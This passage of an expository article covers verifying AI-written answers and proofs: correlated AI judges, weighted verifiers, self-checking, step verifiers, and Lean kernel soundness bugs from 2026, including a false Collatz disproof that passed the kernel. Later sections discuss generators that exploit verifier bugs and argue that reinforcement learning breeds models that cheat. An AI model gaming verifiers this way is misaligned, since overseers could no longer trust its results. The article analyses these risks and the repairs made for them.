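Both cases occur in practice. The paper used published verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, increasing the number of calls from one to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of 1.052, and for correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of 1.026. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, although average precision over all problems hardly changed. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight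 judges.

On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Verdicts also use compute that could generate more candidates. If a verdict takes as much compute as an attempt, a fixed rule of nine verdicts per answer did 1.7 points worse than the best way of dividing the compute on MATH-500, and 3.8 points worse on GPQA. A fixed rule of one verdict did only 0.1 points worse on MATH-500 but 2.6 points worse on GPQA. A user could not have predicted these results from the benchmarks themselves, so it makes sense to try repeated verdicts on a sample of answers whose correctness is known.

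### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of different models should do better than one model asked nine times, provided that the models make different mistakes. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of votes. If n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is one. For any ρ in between, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

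*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

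Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. (Many of these sentence pairs divide people too, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.)

Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote scored 93.3%, barely above their individual scores. Using models from different companies did not help much, since strong ones shared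 about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. When judges disagree with the stored answer on only 8% of the pairs, a few wrong stored answers can give all the judges the same "errors".

Strong and weak judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of about 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The weak judges made different mistakes mostly because they made so many. On a second benchmark, about the safety of responses, the strong models were much less accurate, while the small ones did about as well as before. There the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

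### Weighted votes

A majority vote gives poor verifiers the same weight as good ones. If the verifiers' error rates are known and their errors are independent, it is better to multiply the odds that the answer is correct by τ/f for each verifier that accepts it and by (1 − τ)/(1 − f) for each one that rejects it. But measuring τ and f for every verifier normally requires many answers already known to be right or wrong.

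Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates the error rates from how often the verifiers agree. To see how this can work, suppose each verifier is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

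2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. This gives three equations for the verifiers' accuracies. The only solution in which all three do better than chance is 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. Finding it doesn't require anyone to mark the answers. Weaver solves a more general version, with a separate τ and f for each verifier, and discards the least useful verifiers. It needs correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right.

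Using 33 judges and scoring models of up to 72 billion parameters, Weaver picked a correct answer from Llama 3.3 70B's candidates 87.7% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, scored 86.7% on the same tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a gain of 13.5% over majority voting among the answers and 17.1% over a plain average of the verifiers' scores. Because running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, they also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for checking.

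The calculation fails when verifiers share mistakes, because they then agree more often, which inflates the estimated accuracy of both. Two copies of the same bad verifier would always agree and look perfect. Shared mistakes may be one reason results vary so much between tasks. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, for example, Weaver's combined scores selected well on MATH-500 but badly on GPQA.

Kohli found much less to gain from weighting. Standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels. Each of Kohli's judges was right between 64% and 72% of the time on the main dataset, so weighting some more than others could help only a little. The verifiers in the Weaver experiments differed by up to 37.5 points, so choosing which ones to trust mattered a great deal.

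### Models that check their own answers

The easiest judge to set up is the model that wrote the answer, but that judge also shares the most errors with the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. For each pair of generator and judge, they calculated how much higher the share of correct answers was among those the judge accepted than among all the generator's answers. The gain was largest with judges from a different model family, smaller with other models from the generator's family, and smallest when the generator judged its own answers.

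The more problems a model could solve, the larger the share of its own wrong answers it accepted, and the same held for wrong answers from other models in its family. One explanation is that a strong model has already checked its work while answering, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it cannot recognise. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

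Self-checks therefore tend to fail by accepting wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, the odds that a model misjudged its own answer were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejects 1% of its correct answers would accept 36% of its wrong ones. Self-review is still common where nothing better is available. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave GPT models 200 open conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and they proposed resolutions for 125. A new instance of the same model reviewed each proposal, so the paper warns that the pass rates do not show how many conjectures the models settled.

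A second model can help check an answer without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the answer to another model and measure how improbable each word is under that model. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more improbable than a randomly chosen correct one 73% of the time. Using the generator's own uncertainty instead gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The second model had to come from a different family but did not have to be larger. A score of 73% is far too low to certify that an answer is correct, but the method takes only a single pass through the second model, so it could be used to choose which answers get a check that needs more computation.

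### How well current models judge proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard for AI models to judge because there is often no final answer to compare, and one wrong step invalidates the proof. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. In Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, six models judged AI-written proofs for olympiad problems, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both of Gemini's error rates were 12.3%, an acceptance would multiply the odds that a proof is correct by about 7.

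The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt that required strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. The small models more often accepted flawed proofs. They typically either repeated the faulty argument and judged it convincing, or supplied a missing justification themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

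Naik and colleagues exploited this sensitivity by using Claude Code, a programming agent, to search for prompts that made one open model look for different kinds of error. Twelve prompts together caught 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. But individual prompts rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof at the first objection would have discarded too many correct ones. The final version makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. It raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1%, in several cases to the level of the large ones. In the propensity model, asking a different question can lower q for a wrong answer that would pass if the same question were asked nine times.

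A method can also use extra calls where the judge is least certain. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) have a model write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, with further ratings for the grades that still look promising. The resulting grades agreed with human grades better than a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings did. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The main test set was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the solutions.

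The judges do worse on research-level work. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on unpublished formulas in number theory, received 228 submissions in the summer of 2026. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna to grade the proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models' grades matched the human verdicts 66.2% of the time. False acceptances made up 7.1% of all verdicts on proofs and 23.6% of those on supporting code.

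They then had the models first summarise the proof and the code separately, list the problems in each, and compare the two lists. This cut false acceptances to 4.9% for proofs and 11.7% for code. Agreement with the human graders rose from 54.2% to 63.3% on code but fell to 63.3% on proofs, where the models now rejected more correct work. That may be a good trade for a loop that can try again. The models tested were not their developers' strongest, and the human graders had seen AI summaries of the same submissions, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the models' verdicts.

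Giving the judge the correct answer makes grading much easier, but the judge still makes mistakes. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared responses to mathematics problems with a reference answer and still wrongly accepted about 4% of all the responses it graded.

### A check after every step

Suppose an answer takes 50 steps and the generator gets each step right 90% of the time. The whole answer is right with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a perfect verifier checks only finished answers, the loop generates about 194 answers, or 9,700 steps, on average to get a correct one. If the verifier checks every step instead, the loop repeats only the step that failed. Each step takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole answer takes about 56 step attempts.

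Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give a more extreme example. A generator writes zeros and ones at random, and only the string of D zeros is correct. On average, checking only whole strings takes 2^D × D calls to the generator, while checking each digit as it is written takes 2D. For D = 50, that is about 56 quadrillion calls compared with 100.

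Their step verifier has to decide whether the text so far can still become a correct answer. Checking that the latest step is valid isn't enough, because every line of a proof can be true without leading to the conclusion. This decision can also be much harder than checking a finished answer. Suppose the problem is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only takes addition, but deciding whether a partial choice can still reach the total is the original problem with a shorter list, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

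Real step checks also make mistakes. Suppose 90% of proposed steps are correct, and the check accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. By the precision formula, an accepted step is wrong with probability 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%. At that rate, 24% of finished 50-step answers contain at least one wrong step, and 67% of 200-step answers do. To keep this to 1% for 50-step answers, the check could accept only about 0.18% of wrong steps.

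Even so, checking each step is far better than checking only the finished answer with the same f. Only 0.5% of whole answers are correct, so 91% of those that passed such a check would be wrong. Step checks do better because each step is right 90% of the time before it is checked. If a final check with f = 5% made errors independently of the step checks, adding it would raise the precision from 76% to 98%, and each accepted answer would take about 72 steps on average.

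That condition is doubtful when the same model does both. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) had an agent check proofs one deduction at a time and confirm each suspected flaw before rejecting the proof. The flawed proofs that passed relied on false mathematical claims that the model lacked the knowledge to reject, so a final check by the same model would probably miss them too.

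In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models check single steps. Human experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. A step also counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

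GPT-5 was the best at checking steps, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 70.6% for identifying the first error (or the absence of one). If both of its error rates for checking steps were 13.5%, 58% of the finished answers in the 50-step example would contain a wrong step. Weaker checkers accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones.

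False rejections matter much less while the generator is still writing than afterwards. If a correct step is rejected during writing, the generator only has to try once more. If a judge instead reads a finished 50-step proof and rejects it whenever any step looks wrong, a 2% chance of rejecting each correct step means it rejects 64% of correct proofs. This may partly explain why the strict step-by-step prompt did so badly in the olympiad tests.

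### Backtracking

A loop that never revisits an accepted step can get stuck. If the check has accepted a step that can't lead to a correct answer, retrying the next step won't help. Backtracking means erasing some accepted steps and continuing from an earlier point.

Botta and colleagues use a simple version. When a trained verifier rejects the text so far, the program deletes the last few pieces, replaces them with the generator's most probable choices and continues. It can do this only a fixed number of times. When the model CodeLlama wrote test cases for Python functions, this method produced more accurate and more varied results than the usual methods and used less compute.

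*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory of step-by-step checking. Its step verifier estimates the chance that the generator, continuing from the current step, will produce a correct answer. The algorithm should produce correct answers in the same proportions as the generator would if its wrong answers were discarded, which is a stronger goal than finding a single correct answer.

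Small errors in the estimates can accumulate. In one of their examples, the generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the verifier overrates every text that ends in "a" by 20%. A program that picks each letter according to these estimates writes "a" 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. A 400-letter answer then contains "a" 218 times on average instead of 200, almost two standard deviations too many. The output deviates further from what it should be as the answer gets longer.

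Their algorithm, VGB, instead moves back and forth at random, adding steps and erasing them. Say the estimate for the current text is 0.4, and the generator is equally likely to continue with either of two steps, whose estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. VGB gives erasing the last step a weight of 0.4, and gives each continuation a weight equal to its probability times its estimate, which is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. So when VGB moves, it goes back half the time. If both continuations had an estimate of only 0.1, their weights would add up to 0.1, and it would go back 80% of the time. Low estimates later on thus counteract an earlier overestimate. An inflated estimate makes VGB move to a piece of text more often, but also makes it step back from that text more often, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

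The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true chance and that finished answers can be checked exactly. VGB then produces answers in proportions as close as desired to the right ones. For answers of H steps, a run takes about H² moves, because an aimless walk needs about that many to cover a distance of H. A run that ends on an unfinished answer must be repeated, which brings the total to about H³, though a known modification reduces this to H². In the example where each step is right 90% of the time, a loop that checked only finished answers would take about 280 billion steps to produce a correct 200-step answer. For the same length, H² is 40,000 and H³ is 8 million, though both figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

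Correctness still comes from the exact final check, and the step estimates only help the algorithm reach a correct answer sooner, so the theorem does not make an unsound verifier sound. Read literally, "within a fixed factor" also requires the estimate to be exactly zero once a correct answer is no longer possible, a condition that a trained model will rarely meet.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for when the estimates are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check. The method then needs on the order of H⁵ moves, and the result guarantees only that typical correct answers don't become too rare in the output. The chance of a correct answer may shrink in proportion to 1/H, but not exponentially.

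The experiments were small, with tasks such as balancing brackets and writing Python test cases with a model of half a billion parameters. VGB mostly matched the intended proportions better than the program that never goes back, but it usually needed more computation. On one artificial task, where the verifier's estimates became informative only some steps after a mistake, VGB also found correct answers faster, and its lead grew as the answers got longer.

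## Proof checkers as verifiers of AI-written proofs

If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof assistant can check it without an AI judge. The proof assistant tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is missing. This is the closest AI comes to the textbook conversion, although in July 2026 a proof assistant accepted a false proof that AI had helped to write.

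### From a formal statement to a checked proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular one among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. With an AI model as the generator, the loop goes as follows:

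1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The model writes a proof, usually as a series of commands such as "use induction on n".
3. Lean expands the commands into a proof term, a complete record of the rule or earlier theorem behind each step.
4. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks that the term proves the statement.
5. If the kernel or an earlier part of Lean reports an error, the model tries again.

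For example, Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The statement "0 + n = n for every n" is neither rule, because the 0 is on the left, so it needs a proof by induction. Induction requires two parts. The first is a proof that 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule. The second is a proof that if 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. By the second rule, 0 + (k + 1) equals (0 + k) + 1, which equals k + 1 by assumption. The kernel checks that each part proves what induction requires. If the model supplies a proof of k + 0 = k for the second part, the kernel rejects it, even though k + 0 = k is true.

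Only the kernel has to be correct. The model may guess, and the software that expands its commands may contain bugs, because a mistake in either produces a term that the kernel rejects. The user must still check that the formal statement expresses what they meant. The correctness half of the textbook proof of the Monte Carlo to Las Vegas conversion doesn't require independent attempts, so the model can also read the error messages, reuse parts of failed proofs and keep every lemma that has already passed.

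The loop can also work on a statement and its negation in turn, like the alternating algorithm for ZPP, and return whichever proof passes first. But it may never stop, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof from the axioms.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

People used to write formal proofs by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Both theorems already had proofs on paper. Two months later, AI-written formal proofs settled questions that had been open for decades.

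One of them was VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which differs from the better-known determinant only in its signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can compute the determinant quickly even for large matrices, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

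Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic's proof shows that for a matrix with n rows, the number of operations grows at least as fast as e raised to some multiple of (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds every polynomial, because n^k equals e^(k log n). OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's comes with 440,000, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions far stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally require.

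Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that much. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathematicians still have to work out why the argument works, but they can know the theorem is true without understanding the proof or knowing how Claude found it.

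Checking also took much less time than solving. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, while the fastest independent checker went through the finished proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland (2026) logged these times on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Compiling such a proof from its source code takes more computing resources. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

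### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It did not use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the disproof passed.

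Lean lets users define new kinds of data, such as trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these nested definitions by rewriting them into simpler ones. If a definition had parameters that the data never used, the rewriting dropped them and the kernel never checked them. A proof could therefore use a meaningless expression as one of those parameters and derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" any statement. The mistake was in the kernel's code and did not affect the logic it implements.

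Nanoda did check the parameters that the kernel skipped, but the old copy had an unrelated bug and didn't check a name inside one type of expression. The false proof used that type of expression in the place the kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

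On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and published a new version of Lean the same day. In the notice for Lean version 4.32.2 (2026), they warned that the bug could be exploited even with comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and urged users to update nanoda.

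Ordinary Lean commands could not have triggered the bug, because the software that expands them would have rejected the meaningless expression. The false proof used metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura calls the idea misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. If the kernel were safe only when other software filtered out bad proofs, that software would have to be trusted too, and the design would lose its main advantage.

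### Accidental errors and deliberate search

Lean's developers had long advised users to recheck important proofs with a second kernel. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this worked well for many years, during which people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. But in 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs.

A proof that is wrong by mistake will hardly ever hit such a flaw. If one in a billion does, then by the N × f bound, the chance that the checker accepts any of a million wrong proofs is at most 0.1%.

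Now suppose the generator tries whatever might pass. Each attempt at a theorem produces a genuine proof with probability p and a working exploit with probability e, so the share of accepted proofs that are genuine is p/(p + e). If e is one in 100,000, that share is 99.9% when p is one in 100 and 9% when p is one in a million. Harder theorems have a lower p, but e stays the same because a contradiction can be used to prove any theorem. So a flaw that hardly matters for a homework exercise could account for most of the accepted proofs of a famous open problem.

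Repeating the check doesn't help, because a kernel is a fixed program and will accept the same false proof every time. Anyone can also study the kernel, and once a generator has found an exploit, it can reuse it for every other theorem, which raises e to nearly 1. A verifier therefore has to stay reliable even against a generator optimised to pass it.

People disagree about whether models will do this unprompted. One side of a public wager, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean will be no exception. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But a developer who uses the kernel's verdicts as a training signal rewards an exploit as much as a real proof, so it seems unwise to rely on models continuing to avoid exploits.

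### More flaws, and the repairs

Other people found flaws in Lean with the help of AI that summer, and different checks stop different ones.

The simplest safeguard is to replay a proof outside the session that produced it. When Lean processes a file, code in that file can run in the same process as the kernel and tamper with it. According to Lean's notice for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug of this kind. The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, which can't run anything, and check it in a fresh process. Lean 4.33.0, released in August, fixed at least five bugs that could let the kernel accept a false proof. According to its release notes (2026), only two of them also worked on exported proofs, including the Collatz bug.

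A second check lists the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any assumptions slipped into the proof. Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a function for cutting up text whose compiled version and mathematical definition gave different results. A proof that relied on both could reach a contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting such a proof. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof depended on trusting the compiler, and the list showed this as a fourth axiom. A bug in the kernel itself might not appear in the list.

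Using several kernels helps because any one of them can have bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, including the other bug that worked on exported proofs. Nanoda caught all of them. But the kernels have to be different. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official one because its author had carried over that part of the design.

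Even two kernels with unrelated bugs are less safe than their separate error rates suggest, because a generator that searches needs to find only one file that both wrongly accept. The Collatz disproof was such a file. Still, making it required two separate bugs, and the second had already been fixed in the latest version of nanoda when the disproof appeared. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena, a public collection that anyone can add to. According to Lean's slides (2026), having many checkers helps because when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

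The strongest repair is a kernel proven never to accept a contradiction. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Joachim Breitner began a slightly different project, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory and so produce a certificate for every run. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks.

Its successor, con-leche, has one proof that covers all runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that con-leche had become part of Lean. The proof shows that for every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts, there is an interpretation in set theory that makes all of them true. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out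 both programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic itself. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, and on Mathlib it executes about 30% fewer instructions.

The guarantee still has gaps. It assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The consistency proof was also checked by the official Lean kernel, whose soundness was in question. This circularity matters only if the proof itself exploits a kernel bug, and anyone worried about that can check it with other kernels as well.

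Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, may also have bugs, as may the basic software the program runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in the Rust compiler too, so a false proof that gets past one program should fail in the other.

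The Riemann proof went through all four kinds of check. It relied only on the three standard axioms. Volunteers exported it as plain data, and dozens of people who compiled the code got an identical file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent kernels accepted it.

Sutherland's log also contains a few checks that did not succeed at first. Slightly older copies of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. In each case the checker at first abstained, which took some extra time but could not have let a false proof through.

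### Do the failures undermine trust in Lean?

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, thinks the Collatz bug points to a mistake in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects that Lean's kernel has to handle complicated constructions such as nested definitions. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple principles and derive the rest outside the kernel, where a programming mistake cannot create a contradiction. Paulson traces several earlier bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant with a large kernel, to its handling of recursive functions. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle, which is a simpler system. Breitner also reports a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in other proof assistants too.

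On 30 July Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it breaks down as well. By 1 August de Moura had reported that nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's search had found, so the objection was out of date. The argument for a small kernel holds up better, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

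Buzzard disagrees with two extreme reactions to AI-written proofs in Lean. One is that they are certainly correct because Lean has checked them, and the other is that passing Lean's check means little because kernels have bugs and AI models cheat. The events of 2026 fit his view, since the false disproof lasted three days and the fix took an hour. A formal proof is also a file that anyone can keep, so a repaired kernel can recheck everything the faulty one accepted.

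The Collatz disproof, however, contradicted a famous conjecture, so it was bound to attract experts. A false proof of an obscure lemma, or one of the thousands that a model produces during training, would not get that attention, so the extra kernels have to check it automatically. Lean can now run them with a single command, and its public comparator service runs nanoda by default. But de Moura writes that the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines. Until that changes, the biggest AI-written proofs may receive fewer checks than the Riemann proof did.

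## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A verifier checks an answer against a specification, which states precisely what a correct answer must satisfy. In Lean, the specification is the formal statement of the theorem. If that statement differs from what its author meant, even a perfect kernel will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The false acceptance rate f is still zero for the statement as written, but it can be close to one for the intended theorem.

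Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone who likes to move everything to one side of an equation might write it like this:

For every natural number N, there are primes p and q greater than N with p − (q + 2) = 0.

In ordinary mathematics, this statement is the twin prime conjecture. In Lean it is easy to prove, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 11 − 13 = 0. The equation therefore holds whenever p is at most q + 2, including when p = q. The proof needs only one prime greater than N, which Euclid showed always exists. Writing p = q + 2 instead would restore the intended meaning.

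Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tried a similar trick on a version of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. The formal statement used truncated subtraction, which let the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every number. All six kernel checks in Lean's public comparator service accepted the proof. Adding more kernels doesn't help, because they all check the same statement. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

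In Lean, subtracting two natural numbers must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 gives 0 rather than −1. For similar reasons, dividing by zero gives 0.

### Three questions about "checked in Lean"

When someone announces that Lean has checked a result, there are three things to find out:

1. Is the formal proof valid? The kernel answers this, apart from rare bugs.
2. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.
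3. Does the written proof make the same argument as the formal one? Someone has to compare the two texts.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows why it matters which of these a claim covers. It contained 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Kevin Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code.

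Buzzard offers a series of tests for such a release. The first is to find the main theorem in the Lean code and compare it with the one in the paper. Checking that the code compiles is worthwhile only after that. Around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code fail the first test, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without ever claiming that it stated their main theorems. As of November, nobody had applied the tests systematically to the rest, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

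In December OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

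A formal statement sometimes differs from the published one because the published one is faulty. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a formal proof of a published theorem about quantum verification. The theorem as printed required a parameter k to be at least md, but a later step of the proof needed k to be at least 400md. The formal statement uses the corrected condition.

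### Statements that are too easy

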